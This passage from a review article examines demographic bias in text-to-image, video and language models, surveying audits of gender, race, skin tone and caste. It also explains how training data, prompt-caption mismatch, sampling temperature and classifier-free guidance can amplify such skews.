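The same study had three language models, GPT-4.1, GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2, place fictional students in software teams. When a student's skills suited both core development and interface design, all three models favoured core development more for male names, with odds 1.4 to 2.8 times those for female names. The study therefore found the association between women and interface design in both text and images.

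*A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (Mucher, Pham and colleagues, 2026) tested prompts based on occupations, surnames and places, such as "A person with the last name" followed by a common surname. Imagen 4 Fast, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo and Flux Schnell each generated 100 pictures per prompt, for 50 prompts of each type. The study used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to label the race of each face and compared the results with US census data. Imagen 4 Fast over-represented white people the most, and it had the largest gap for Black people in the surname and place prompts. Stable Diffusion differed most from the census overall but had the widest range of skin tones, so a wide range of skin tones does not mean that a generator matches the population.

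Recent image generators favour light skin more consistently than they favour men. *BAFIS* (2026) tested occupational prompts in English and German and found that every model favoured white faces in both languages. DALL·E 3, however, produced an even gender split, and FLUX.1-dev favoured women in one of the languages.

### Stereotypes that depend on the prompt

A group may be rare in every kind of picture, possibly because the model's training data included too few examples of it, or it may appear mostly in unflattering pictures. Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *BiasIG*, tried to separate these two problems using 47,040 prompts and eight open models, including Stable Diffusion 1.5 and XL. They generated eight pictures per prompt and labelled sex, race and age with a model they had trained for the purpose. They used US labour figures as baselines for occupations and world population figures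 for everything else.

The researchers compared opposite prompts, such as "rich" and "poor". A model that over-represents white people for both is defaulting to the majority in its data, while one that over-represents them for "rich" and under-represents them for "poor" has learned a stereotype. On a scale where 0 means only defaults, 1 means only stereotypes and 0.5 is neutral, all eight models scored between 0.63 and 0.66, a moderate lean towards stereotypes. A shortage of pictures of some groups cannot by itself explain why each group's share changes with the wording.

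BiasIG's main score makes the models look better than they are. It measures how well the groups in the pictures match the baseline:

score = 50 × (cos(p, q) + 1)

Here p lists each group's share in the pictures, q lists its share in the baseline, and cos measures how similar the two lists are, equalling 1 when their proportions match. Shares are never negative, so cos cannot fall below 0 and the score cannot fall below 50. A generator that draws only men for an evenly split job has p = (1, 0) and q = (0.5, 0.5), giving a cosine of 0.71 and a score of 85. The eight models' overall scores, between 82 and 89, therefore do not rule out severe omissions. For "an attractive person", the five models with published figures drew 79% to 100% white people and almost nobody over 30.

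The attractiveness of generated faces also varies by race, even when the prompt does not mention attractiveness. In *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias*, Alvero, Varuvel Dennison and colleagues (2026) generated 51,300 faces with 27 systems, including GPT Image 2, Midjourney v8 and Google's Nano Banana Pro. The main set of prompts combined 14 racial or national labels with two sexes and eight occupations. Three programs trained on human judgements then scored the faces for attractiveness. The programs did not all rank the same group highest, but all three gave the lowest scores to faces prompted as Nigerian, Black and Ethiopian.

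Such programs may be biased against dark skin, so the researchers also ran them on photographs of real people. The gap between white and Black faces was wider in generated pictures than in these photographs, at 0.61 versus 0.23 standard deviations on the main measure and 0.74 versus 0.38 on another. The photographs came from research collections, not the generators' training data, so the result does not show where the extra gap came from. Human raters found generated faces more attractive than photographs within every racial group, but the generators flattered white people more.

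### Skin tone and stigma

Most audits study race and gender at work. In *Bias Amplification in Stable Diffusion's Representation of Stigma Through Skin Tones*, Wilson, Ghosh and Caliskan (2025) instead studied 93 stigmatised identities, including blindness, HIV, homelessness and being transgender. They generated 50 pictures of each with Stable Diffusion 1.5, 2.1 and XL, and compared them with pictures of "a person". A program located the skin in each picture and measured its colour, so nobody had to guess at race.

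Average skin lightness, on a scale from 0 for black to 100 for white, fell from 66.5 in version 1.5 to 57.5 in XL. The researchers see a growing association between stigma and dark skin, but most of the change was general, since the figure for "a person" fell almost as much, from 66.8 to 58.3. Lightness fell further for some groups, from 61 to 38 for "working class or poor" and, between version 2.1 and XL, from 46 to 33 for Black people. In XL, skin was slightly lighter in pictures of the disability group, which covers 11 identities, than in pictures of "a person".

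The study also found that stigmatised people look more alike in the generated images. According to the published abstract, XL showed 60.29% of stigmatised identities with less varied skin tones than people without a stigma, but the full paper gives 60.29% for version 2.1 and 64.82% for XL. Both figures are majorities, but they do not measure the size of the differences. In XL, the average colour difference among pictures of the same identity was 4.56 for stigmatised groups and 4.79 for "a person", and people struggle to see colour differences below about 5. The larger change was that XL made skin tones more uniform for everybody, with both averages falling from around 8 in the earlier versions.

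### Groups that audits overlook

Ghosh's (2026) dissertation, *Exploring Representational Harms of Generative AI Systems upon Historically Marginalized Populations*, reviews ten years of fairness papers and concludes that researchers concentrate on traits that matter everywhere, such as gender and age, or mainly in the West, such as race as Americans understand it. Ghosh argues that they largely neglect hierarchies that shape life elsewhere.

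In Ghosh's own tests of Stable Diffusion, pictures of "a person" had light skin, like those of "a person from Europe" or "from the USA" and unlike those of "a person from Papua New Guinea". They most resembled pictures of men and least resembled pictures of non-binary people. A program that estimates how sexual a picture is, from 0 to 1, gave pictures of women from Venezuela 0.77, from India 0.39 and from the United Kingdom 0.16. The generator's safety filter replaced some pictures with black squares even when the prompt was "a front-facing photo of a woman".

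In a chapter on caste, the hereditary hierarchy that ranks people in much of South Asia, Ghosh measured how similar Stable Diffusion 2.1's pictures were when the prompt did and did not mention a caste. Pictures of an "Indian person" scored 0.71 for similarity with those of an "Indian Vaishya person", a member of one of the higher castes. Pictures of an Indian person at work scored 0.46 with those of an Indian Adivasi person at work, from the indigenous communities outside the caste order. These scores would fit a model that makes Indians look upper-caste by default, but only the second pair of prompts mentioned work, which may account for some of the difference.

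Ghosh also held five focus groups on Indian culture and interviewed people about how generators had depicted their countries. Participants identified harms that can't be found by counting faces, such as exoticism, where the pictures make an ordinary culture look strange and picturesque.

Evidence on disabled and transgender people remains limited. Bianchi's example of a disabled woman at a meeting comes from a single prompt. Wilson and colleagues place transgender people in an "other" category with 19 unrelated identities, including sex offenders and teenage parents, so the category's average does not show the result for transgender people in particular.

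### When the prompt names the group

BiasIG also tested whether models follow explicit instructions about sex, race and age. The eight models usually got sex right, did worse on age, and did worst when the prompt described two people and their relationship. They drew a white husband with an East Asian wife when asked, but failed to draw an East Asian husband with a white wife. Since the models could draw both kinds of person, Luo and colleagues attribute the difference to stereotypes about couples.

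Naming one trait in a prompt can also change another in the images. When the prompt was "tennis player", 51% of the players SDXL Turbo generated were women. Adding "South Asian" lowered the share to 22%, and adding "East Asian" lowered it to 35%, although neither prompt mentioned gender.

### Video

Research on video is at an early stage. *Investigating Social Bias in Narrative Image Generation* (2026) includes case studies of two video generators, OpenAI's Sora 2 Pro and Google's Veo 3.1. They cover the stereotypes that young people are more creative, that blind people rely on others, and that a truck driver is incompetent. The visual associations the researchers had found in still images persisted in the videos, and dialogue and sound also carried some of the bias. The researchers chose these three cases, so the results don't show how common such bias is in generated video.

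*VEAT Quantifies Implicit Associations in Text-to-Video Generator Sora* (2026) adapts a statistical test, first developed for words, to measure whether videos of one group are closer to pleasant or unpleasant content than videos of another. Neither study compares who appears in videos with population figures, so they don't show whether video generators leave out the same groups as image generators.

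### Whether a face can be labelled at all

Nearly all the counts above depend on a person or program deciding the race or gender of a face. Many researchers object that a face does not reveal either. *Algorithmic Gender Prediction Is Illegitimate, But Gender Imputation Can Yield Valid Measurements* (2026) accepts much of this objection but treats generated pictures as a special case, because they show no real person who could be misgendered. Labels on these pictures record only perceived gender, which is also what a viewer takes from the picture. The paper warns that such labels still reinforce narrow ideas about what men and women look like.

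That answers the ethical objection better than the practical one, which is that the labels contain errors. When Luo and colleagues checked CLIP against human labels on 1,000 generated pictures, it matched them on sex 87% of the time and on race 71%. Bianchi and colleagues used CLIP differently, but their exact percentages should be read with some caution for the same reason. The labels also aren't directly comparable with the official statistics used as a baseline, because the statistics record how people describe themselves, while the labels record how a generated face looks. The census may count a Latino worker as Hispanic, while an audit may label a generated picture of one as white.

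Labelling errors cannot easily explain the largest gaps. Gupta and Brown's software labelled 76.4% of faces as men. If the true split had been even, the software would have had to mislabel more than half of the women as men, even if it labelled every man correctly. One of the researchers checked 50 pictures by hand and agreed with the software on 48. The difference between Stable Diffusion 1.5 (77% men) and Stable Diffusion 3 Medium (70%) is less certain, because the software might label faces more accurately in one version's style than in the other's.

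The strongest evidence on race comes from studies that did not have to judge it from faces. Alvero and colleagues took race from the prompt, and Wilson and colleagues measured only skin colour. However, neither method can measure who is missing when the prompt names no group, and no method based on appearance can count people whose identity is not visible. BiasIG leaves out non-binary people for this reason, and the same problem applies to counting transgender people and people with invisible disabilities.

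## Do image generators exaggerate the bias in their own training data?

To test whether a generator exaggerates the bias in its training data, researchers have to compare its pictures with that data. They can do this for early versions of Stable Diffusion, which were trained on the LAION dataset. In the fullest comparison, released in 2023 and published in 2024, Seshadri and colleagues tested Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5, two models from 2022 that newer generators have long since overtaken. The generated pictures were much more skewed by gender than the training pictures for the same jobs, but most of the difference disappeared when the researchers made the two sets of pictures more comparable.

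### The first comparison

The study covered 62 occupations. In the training pictures, some skewed towards men, such as CEO and engineer, and others towards women, such as dietitian and receptionist. The researchers wrote four prompts that did not specify gender: "A photo of the face of" an engineer, for example, "A portrait photo of" an engineer, and a photo of an engineer "smiling" or "at work". Each model made 500 pictures for every pairing of occupation and prompt, or 124,000 in all.

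For the baseline, they searched LAION's captions for each occupation's name and randomly selected 500 of the matching pictures. In both sets, they kept only pictures with a single face and used CLIP to label the person as a man or a woman, dropping any picture where CLIP's confidence was below 90%. Seven people checked 200 of the pictures, and CLIP's labels matched the majority judgment 98% of the time.

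The score measured how much further the generated pictures were from an even split than the training pictures, averaged over occupations and then over prompts. It was 12.57 percentage points for version 1.4 and 12.07 for version 1.5.

### Captions mention gender when it is unexpected

The prompts never state a person's gender, but 59.5% of the training captions do, through a word such as "female", a pronoun or a first name. Caption writers tend to mention gender mainly when it is unexpected. For mechanics, 68% of the training pictures showing women had a caption that stated gender, compared with 30% of those showing men. Across occupations, captions contained female words less often where the pictures showed more women, with a correlation of −0.46.

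The prompt "a photo of a mechanic" most resembles the captions that leave gender out, and women are scarcer in the pictures with those captions. Let w and m be the percentages of women and men in all the training pictures for a job, and let a and b be the fractions of the women's and men's pictures whose captions state gender. The percentage of women among the remaining pictures is then:

100 × w(1 − a) / [w(1 − a) + m(1 − b)]

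Among the training pictures of mechanics, 17.6% show women (w) and 82.4% show men (m). The captions are gender-free for 32% of the women's pictures and 70% of the men's, which gives 17.6 × 0.32 = 5.6 for women and 82.4 × 0.70 = 57.7 for men. Women therefore make up about 9% of the pictures with gender-free captions, half their share overall. When the prompt asked for the face of a mechanic, 1.6% of the pictures generated by version 1.4 showed women. The amplification is 16 points when measured against all the mechanic pictures, but only about 7 when measured against those with gender-free captions.

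Seshadri and colleagues illustrate the effect with a simplified example, in which women appear in 25% of all the training pictures of engineers, 40% of those whose captions state gender and 10% of those whose captions don't. The model also draws women 10% of the time, which matches the training pictures whose captions are most like the prompt. The gap measured in the paper's appendix is wider. Women are 20.6% of the engineers in the training pictures but between 0% and 2.6% of those drawn by version 1.4, depending on the prompt. The captions therefore probably explain only part of the gap for engineers.

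Captions and prompts can also differ in meaning. In LAION, a "president" may run a business association or a basketball team, but the model mostly generated heads of state, often American ones. Some captions also hint at gender without stating it, such as one about a "muscular bearded athlete". To reduce these differences, the researchers used a program to score how similar each caption was to the prompts, and kept the 500 closest captions for each occupation. This raised the average similarity from 0.39 to 0.70, out of a maximum of 1. The selected training images for "president" mostly showed world leaders.

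### How much amplification was left

The table shows the amplification in percentage points, for each prompt and on average.

| Training pictures in the baseline | Face | Portrait | Smiling | At work | Average, version 1.4 | Average, version 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All captions naming the occupation | 10.24 | 17.57 | 10.77 | 11.68 | 12.57 | 12.07 |
| Captions without gender words | 6.49 | 13.58 | 7.09 | 7.49 | 8.66 | 7.97 |
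| Captions resembling the prompt | 3.59 | 12.62 | 5.58 | 5.27 | 6.76 | 6.01 |
| Both restrictions | 1.11 | 8.72 | 3.06 | 4.05 | 4.35 | 3.59 |

*The four prompt columns are for version 1.4.*

With both restrictions, about two thirds of version 1.4's amplification disappeared. The remainder was statistically different from zero for the "portrait" and "at work" prompts, but not for "face" and "smiling". The "smiling" prompt may still have caused some amplification, since its 3.06 points is not far below the 4.05 that was significant.

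In a final test, the researchers used the training captions themselves as prompts and generated ten pictures from each. Amplification fell to 0.68 points, but this figure understates the model's tendency to amplify bias, because most of the captions specified a gender and the model drew that gender 98.41% of the time. For captions without gender words, amplification was 2.05 points. Both figures are small but statistically different from zero. The researchers treat this test as a lower bound on amplification, since even captions without gender words contain details that users' prompts usually lack.

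The "paradox" in the paper's title is Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern in a whole population disappears or reverses within its subgroups. In the engineer example, when the text omits gender, the model draws 10% women, the same share as in the matching training pictures. When the text states a gender, the model nearly always draws it, so there is almost no amplification in either group. The 15-point gap appears only when pictures generated from gender-free prompts are compared with training pictures that have both kinds of caption. The real results fit the paradox less neatly, because some amplification remained within the subgroups.

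### What the averages hide

Small changes in a prompt's wording could determine whether the model exaggerated the shortage of women in an occupation or reversed it. Women were 30.2% of the surgeons in the training pictures. They were 15.6% of the surgeons in version 1.4's portraits, but 82.5% in its pictures of surgeons at work. For attorneys, the share of women was 29.2% in the training pictures, 9.4% in portraits and 65.1% in pictures of attorneys at work.

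The averages also leave out occupations that switched from mostly women to mostly men, or the reverse, between the training pictures and the generated ones. Five switched for every prompt in both versions: assistant, author, dentist, painter and supervisor. Women made up 65.2% of supervisors in the training pictures and between 5% and 18% in the pictures version 1.4 generated. For authors, the share of women rose from 42.8% to between 53% and 84%. These are some of the largest changes in the study, and the researchers could not explain them.

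### Whether the model mirrors its data

Seshadri and colleagues conclude that the model "nearly mimics" the bias in its data when its prompts are training captions. But they accept that users are unlikely to enter prompts that match the captions exactly. People type a few words instead, so they see the larger skew.

Both claims can be true because they use different baselines. The model's images were 4.35 points more skewed than the training pictures most comparable to the prompts, and its images for short prompts were 12.57 points more skewed than the whole collection. A user who asks for a mechanic gets a smaller share of women than LAION contains, even if the model has correctly learned that captions without gender words usually accompany pictures of men.

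If the model mirrors its data, the developer should change which pictures it learns from. Adding pictures labelled "female mechanic" would probably do little for the prompt "a mechanic", though, because women's share of the pictures with gender-free captions would stay the same. If the problem is a mismatch between captions and prompts, the developer can keep the pictures and change the captions. Seshadri and colleagues suggest that crowd workers or software could rewrite captions to resemble users' prompts. For mechanics, deleting every gender word from the captions would raise women's share of the pictures with gender-free captions from about 9% to 17.6%.

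An image generator that reproduced its training data exactly would still under-represent women in some jobs. Women are 48% of American scientists, according to the labour figures that Gupta and Brown used, but 33.4% of the scientists in Seshadri's sample of training pictures. Averaged over the four prompts, they were about 27% of the scientists that Stable Diffusion 1.5 drew. Roughly two thirds of the shortfall relative to the labour figures was therefore already in the training data.

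The study covers only gender, and only men and women, so it cannot show how the model treats non-binary people or whether it exaggerates racial bias. Its captions and prompts are all in English, and the software used to infer gender from names in captions probably works worse on non-Western names. The study used CLIP to label the pictures, but Stable Diffusion also uses CLIP's text encoder to interpret prompts. CLIP's training data is not public, so the researchers could not separate the encoder's bias from bias that arose elsewhere in the system. Some of what looks like amplification of bias in LAION may be bias copied faithfully from CLIP's training data.

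### Later studies of images

Later researchers have disagreed about how to settle the question. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Analysis in Unconditional Image Generative Models*, call the evidence inconclusive. They contrast Seshadri's result with that of Friedrich and colleagues, who reported amplification when they chose training pictures by their similarity to the prompt instead of searching the captions. Roos and colleagues considered a LAION baseline for "lawyer" too complex to estimate because captions and prompts differ, so they measured only how the bias changed with the generator's settings.

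Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) made a much larger comparison in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*. They used software to label about 200 million people in a smaller LAION collection. For each of more than 2,000 words, such as "sailor" and "homeowner", they compared women's share of the pictures with that word in the caption with women's share of the pictures that Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.4 generated for it. A straight line based on the share in the captioned pictures accounted for 64% of the variation between words in the share generated by version 1.1, and 63% for version 1.4.

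This is good evidence that the gender bias comes largely from the data, but it doesn't measure amplification, because a generator that doubled every skew could still fit a straight line perfectly. Girrbach and colleagues attribute the unexplained part to indirect associations between words, more complicated effects of the data, or amplification by the model. Their baseline also includes captions that state gender, so the mismatch that Seshadri found may account for some of the unexplained part. Stable Diffusion was also trained on parts of a larger LAION collection, which the researchers only assumed to be similar to the one they studied.

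The study does not show whether Stable Diffusion copies, weakens or exaggerates the racial associations in its training data, because too few of the relevant captions came with pictures of people who were not white. Those associations were strong. People who looked Middle Eastern were about three times as common in pictures with crime-related words in their captions as in the whole collection, and people who looked Black were one and a half times as common.

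The clearest test for race is older and used a different kind of generator. In *Studying Bias in GANs through the Lens of Race*, Maluleke, Thakkar and colleagues (2022) trained generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network makes pictures and another learns to distinguish them from real ones. Their three main training sets each contained 12,000 faces, of which 20%, 50% or 80% were of Black people and the rest of white people. Online workers judged the race of 1,000 generated faces per model. Each training set's racial mix fell within the margin of error for the generated faces, so the models appeared to copy it. With 1,000 faces and a true share of 20%, that margin is about 2.5 percentage points either way, so the test rules out large amplification but not small amplification. The balance worsened only when the researchers used a setting that improves picture quality by reducing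 variety.

These GANs produced faces without any text prompt, so captions could not distort the comparison. Zhang and colleagues removed text from diffusion models for the same reason. They trained models on celebrity photographs labelled for 40 traits and generated 10,000 faces at each stage of training. For traits with fairly clear categories, such as being male, being bald or wearing glasses, the average change from the training data fell to 0.71 points. For traits on a spectrum, such as looking young or smiling, the average change was at least 3.25 points.

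Part of that difference comes from the measurement, because many faces fall close to the classifier's line between "young" and "not young", and a slight change in the pictures moves a lot of them across it. The scores also measure only how far the models drifted from their data, not whether they increased the majority's share. Still, the small change in traits such as gender suggests that the basic generator adds little bias without a prompt or guidance.

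The type of generator may matter, but the evidence conflicts. *Analyzing Bias in Diffusion-based Face Generation Models* (2023) found that diffusion models strayed further from balanced training data than GANs did, especially when the GANs had plenty of data. Zhang and colleagues found that a GAN strayed further from its training data than their largest diffusion model did. Their smaller diffusion model also strayed further than the largest one, so model size may matter as much as design.

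### The same question for text

*Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) calls language models "not just mirrors but amplifiers of bias" and argues that studies typically find stronger effects in the output than in the training data or the people who wrote it. But the training data and the people who wrote it are separate baselines, and few studies have measured the training data directly.

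Thaler and colleagues' work on the language model OLMo is the closest counterpart to Seshadri's study. They sampled up to 100,000 documents for each of 220 occupations and counted the gendered words in sentences that named the occupation. They also generated more than 3 million responses to prompts such as "On a typical day, the" followed by a job. The average distance from an even gender split was 25 points in the data and 35 in the basic model, or 10 points of amplification by Seshadri's formula. From the data to the model, women's share fell by 15.7 points in farming, fishing and forestry, but rose by 2.7 points in cleaning jobs.

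The mismatch that produced the apparent amplification in images may also account for some of the 10 points. A sentence about "the female mechanic" counts towards women in the training data, while the prompts never mention gender. Thaler and colleagues did not repeat the comparison using only text that resembles their prompts, but they did show that changing the prompts and sampling settings made little difference to the basic model's results.

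Further training can push a model in a direction its data doesn't explain. In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) had four successive stages of a newer model, OLMo 3, write 9,600 stories about workers in 15 occupations, without specifying the workers' gender. The odds that a worker was a woman were 2.31 times the basic model's after training on example answers, 2.77 times after preference tuning and 3.14 times after a final stage that rewarded correct solutions. If the basic model wrote about a woman half the time, the final model would do so about 76% of the time.

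The example answers contained only 7.7% more female words than male ones, and most of their mentions of the 15 occupations referred to men, so neither figure explains the shift towards women. The ranking of jobs was still stereotyped, with carpenters the least likely to be women and secretaries the most likely. Gadhia and colleagues did not examine the much larger body of text used to train the basic model, so their study cannot show whether that model amplified the bias in it.

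For race, *A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions* (2026) compared a medical language model with its training text. On one measure, 7 of 12 associations between a word and a racial group ran in the opposite direction to those in the text. For example, "refused" was more strongly linked with Black and Hispanic patients in the text, but the model made it less likely for both groups. The model and the text both linked "refusing" with Black patients. The audit classifies results by direction, so even the five matches do not show whether the model made an association stronger.

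## Why would a model exaggerate a pattern instead of copying it?

Seshadri and colleagues still found some amplification after they matched the captions to the prompts. This is puzzling, because training should teach a model to copy. Suppose that engineers in a language model's training text are "he" 75% of the time and "she" 25% of the time. For each word, training penalises the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that actually came next. If the model gives "he" a probability of q, the average penalty is:

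−0.75 ln(q) − 0.25 ln(1 − q)

The penalty is smallest, at 0.56, when the model gives "he" a probability of exactly 75%. It rises to 0.65 at 90% and becomes infinite at 100%, because the model then gives no probability to something that does happen. A perfectly trained model would therefore reproduce the 75/25 split. The skew can still grow after training, when software turns the probabilities into an answer or a picture. It can also grow during training, which may stop before the penalty reaches its minimum or continue with a different goal.

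### Picking one answer

Suppose a model writing a story gives "he" a probability of 60% and "she" 40%. If the software always picks the most likely word, every story will be about a man, so a 60/40 split becomes 100/0. Programs that label photographs usually work this way, reporting whichever label scores highest. That fits Wang and Russakovsky's finding that moving the cut-off for "man" removed almost all the measured amplification in one collection.

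Chatbots usually pick at random instead, but a setting called the temperature, T, changes the odds first. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

new probability of an option = p^(1/T) / (sum of p^(1/T) over all the options)

At a temperature of 0.5, the power is 2. The two probabilities become 0.6² = 0.36 and 0.4² = 0.16, so the probability of "he" rises to 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.16), or about 69%. The table shows the larger group's share for other splits and temperatures.

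| Original split | T = 2 | T = 1 | T = 0.5 | Always the likeliest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60/40 | 55% | 60% | 69% | 100% |
| 75/25 | 63% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
| 90/10 | 75% | 90% | 99% | 100% |

A low temperature favours whichever option is already more common, so it would make more of the engineers in a model's text male and more of the nurses female. It acts on each word or fragment separately, so most of the effect on gender comes at the first word that sets a person's gender, such as "he", because later pronouns mostly match it.

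Temperature cannot fully explain the exaggeration in text. Thaler and colleagues found that changing the sampling settings made little difference to the gender skew in the basic version of OLMo, so most of that skew must already have been in the model's probabilities.

### How guidance works

Image generators have a comparable control in the guidance scale. The usual method comes from Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, who compared guidance to sampling at a low temperature, since both give up variety for quality. During training, the network sometimes sees a picture without its caption. It therefore learns to remove noise in two ways, one for a picture of an engineer, say, and one for a picture of anything at all. At each step of generation, the software makes both predictions and exaggerates the difference between them:

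guided prediction = (1 + w) × (prediction with the prompt) − w × (prediction without it)

Here w is the guidance scale, and w = 0 means no guidance. Some papers and programs use 1 to mean no guidance, so their 7.5 is 6.5 in this formula.

In an idealised version of the method, the probability of a picture x for a prompt y becomes:

guided probability ∝ p(x|y)^(1+w) · p(x)^(−w)

The symbol ∝ means that the results still need rescaling to add up to 1. The formula gives more weight to pictures that are more common with the prompt than without it. For example, suppose "man" and "woman" are the only two possible pictures, and that 75% of engineers and 50% of all people in the training pictures are men.

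| Guidance scale | Men | Women | Men's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| w = 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 75% |
| w = 1 | 0.75² / 0.5 = 1.125 | 0.25² / 0.5 = 0.125 | 90% |
| w = 2 | 0.75³ / 0.5² = 1.6875 | 0.25³ / 0.5² = 0.0625 | 96% |

The odds that an engineer is a man start at 3 to 1. Each extra unit of w triples them, because the odds of being a man are three times as high among engineers as among people in general. If 75% of all the people in the pictures were men, guidance would leave the share of men among engineers at 75%, however high w was.

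Real generators follow this formula only approximately. At Stable Diffusion 1.5's default guidance setting, 7.5 on the scale where 1 means no guidance, the formula predicts about one woman in 3,800 pictures of engineers, and real output is far less extreme. *Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector* (Bradley and Nakkiran, 2024) proves that neither of two standard sampling methods produces the probabilities the formula gives, and that the two methods differ from each other. *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance* (2026) attributes the mismatch to guidance combining the two predictions at every level of noise. Combining two noisy distributions gives a different result from combining the clean ones and then adding noise.

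The worked example also ignores everything in a picture except gender. In *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) worked out when the example's conclusion holds for whole pictures. They proved that, in the idealised distribution, each group's share stays the same at every guidance scale if the model rates pictures of the different groups as matching the prompt equally well. Guidance therefore increases the share of men among pictured engineers only if the model rates pictures of men as better matches for "engineer".

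### Guidance in text-to-image generators

Kim's team measured the effect in three generators. For each of 33 occupations, they generated pictures at five guidance scales and recorded the share of women. In FLUX.2, a recent model, the share varied by an average of 15.9 percentage points between scales. Chance probably accounts for part of this, since each measurement used only about 100 pictures. In a similar test of four racial groups in Stable Diffusion 3, the shares varied by 20.2 points, so guidance seems to affect the racial mix too.

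Stronger guidance exaggerated male majorities more often than female ones, especially in FLUX.2. The researchers compared low and high guidance for 25 occupations, with four prompts each, and used US labour figures to decide which gender was the majority in each occupation. In FLUX.2, stronger guidance increased the majority's share in 96% of cases where men were the majority, but in only 40% of those where women were. Where the share rose, it rose by an average of 18.2 points for men and 13.1 for women. The gap was much smaller in Stable Diffusion 3, where the majority's share rose in 75% of male-majority cases and 71% of female-majority cases.

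The formula suggests why. Guidance compares the pictures for a prompt with those the model would make without one, and in both models the pictures without a prompt seem to lean towards women. The researchers inferred this from the share of women at which guidance switched from pushing towards men to pushing towards women, about 61% in Stable Diffusion 3 and 63% in FLUX.2. If FLUX.2 would draw 60% women for a job without guidance, a scale of w = 1 lowers that to 57% in the idealised formula, because 60% is below 63% even though it is a majority.

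To test the explanation, Kim and colleagues shifted the empty prompt towards men. The crossing points moved to 52% and 50%, as the explanation predicts. The gap in amplification between the two sides shrank from 3.8 points to 0.3 in Stable Diffusion 3, but only from 8.2 to 4.7 in FLUX.2, the newer model, so something else must also favour men there.

Guidance can only amplify an association the model already has. In *Efficient Fairness Auditing Across Guidance Scales in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Rahman, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) tested three prompts on Stable Diffusion 1.5 at guidance scales up to 20. Lawyers looked consistently masculine and librarians consistently feminine, while a lead scientist in a laboratory stayed close to even at every scale. The scientist prompt was long and mentioned goggles and a lab coat, so its result may not apply to the word "scientist" alone.

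### One trained model, more bias or less

Seshadri's comparison used fixed settings, whereas Roos and colleagues kept the trained model the same and changed only the settings. They measured the share of pictures that follow the link built into the data. For example, if most of the "young" faces in a dataset are women, a picture of a young woman follows the link.

The researchers trained their own models on three datasets in which they knew the strength of the link:

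- **Biased MNIST** consists of handwritten digits, most of which have a background colour that goes with the digit, such as red for 0 and green for 1.
- **Multi-Color MNIST** gives each digit two background colours, one on the left and one on the right.
- **BFFHQ** consists of faces in which "young" mostly goes with women and "old" with men.

They also tested Stable Diffusion 2.1 with the prompt "A portrait photo of a lawyer". A program matched each digit's background to the nearest colour, and a vision-language model judged the gender of the faces.

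On both Biased MNIST and BFFHQ, bias rose with the guidance scale, from below the level in the training data at low guidance to above it at high guidance. In one test with two digits, 90% of the training pictures followed the link. The same trained model produced pictures that followed it less than 80% of the time without guidance and more than 90% of the time with strong guidance.

The size of the effect on faces is harder to judge, because the paper gives two figures for the bias in BFFHQ. The share of faces that follow the link is 95% in the dataset description but 99.5% in the chart of the guidance results. The supplement uses both figures, in different charts. At 95%, guidance could add up to 5 points, but at 99.5% it could add no more than half a point. The digits are better evidence, both for this reason and because a program can identify a background colour more reliably than a gender.

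A version with all ten digits supports the account of guidance above. Under strong guidance, the model exaggerated the bright colours linked to the digits 0 to 5, but the grey background linked to 9 disappeared completely. Grey lies at the centre of the colour range, close to the average of all the training pictures, and guidance pushes pictures away from that average. So guidance does not simply favour the majority, since the model stopped drawing grey 9s even though most 9s in the data were grey.

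The number of steps the generator takes to remove noise, which users often reduce to save time, also mattered. As the number of steps increased, the share of men in Stable Diffusion's pictures of lawyers rose from 94.9% to 98.7%, so women fell from about one lawyer in 20 to one in 77. The sample at the largest number of steps had only 673 usable pictures, but its margin of error is about one percentage point, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The men's share was still rising after a score for picture quality had levelled off.

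This result shows that two audits of the same model can disagree only because one used more steps. It is not evidence that Stable Diffusion amplified its training data, because Roos's team had no figure for lawyers in that data. The researchers suggest that using very few steps causes numerical errors, which push some pictures from the typical result towards rarer ones. On this view, the low figure is partly due to these errors, and a very large number of steps best shows what the model has learned.

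In the digit models, adding more fresh random noise during generation went with more bias, although the researchers had predicted that it would produce more rare pictures and so reduce the bias. Noise at the very start and the very end made no difference, probably because the background colour could not yet be influenced at the start and was already settled by the end. Their explanation, which is plausible but untested, is that most paths from noise to a finished picture lead to a typical one, so a random jump between paths is more likely to land on a biased path than on an unbiased one. In the supplement, they still suggest adding noise early to reduce bias, which is hard to reconcile with these results.

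### Learning the easy pattern first

Settings like these act on a finished model, but exaggeration can start during training. In *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*, Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022) created an artificial bias whose strength they could control. They sorted pictures of objects into two classes and inverted some of them, so that inverted and normal pictures stood in for two social groups. In one experiment, they inverted 80% of the pictures in one class and 20% in the other. They then trained models to name each picture's class.

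Early in training, the models amplified the bias heavily. Inversion is easier to recognise than the object in a picture, so relying on it is the quickest way to reduce the penalty. A model that relied only on inversion would put every inverted picture into the first class, turning an 80/20 pattern into 100/0. Accuracy was high from the start for pictures that fitted the pattern and very low for those that did not. As the models learned to recognise the objects, the amplification declined, though it rose slightly near the end.

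The next experiment swapped the roles, so that the model had to detect inversion and the object defined the group. The model's early predictions were now less biased than the data. Another test blended a "group" picture with a "class" picture and varied how visible each was. The models dampened the bias when the group picture was faint and amplified it when the group picture was the clearer of the two.

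If this carries over to pictures of people, models should exaggerate most when gender or skin colour is easier to see than whatever the model has to recognise. *Men Also Do Laundry* (2022) offers some support, as it found consistently low amplification from gender to object in a collection where people are often not the main subject. Hall and colleagues found that amplification was lowest in models of medium capacity. They think small models depend on the easy signal because they can learn little else, while very large ones have enough capacity to use it as an extra clue. Beyond a certain point, more training data reduced amplification.

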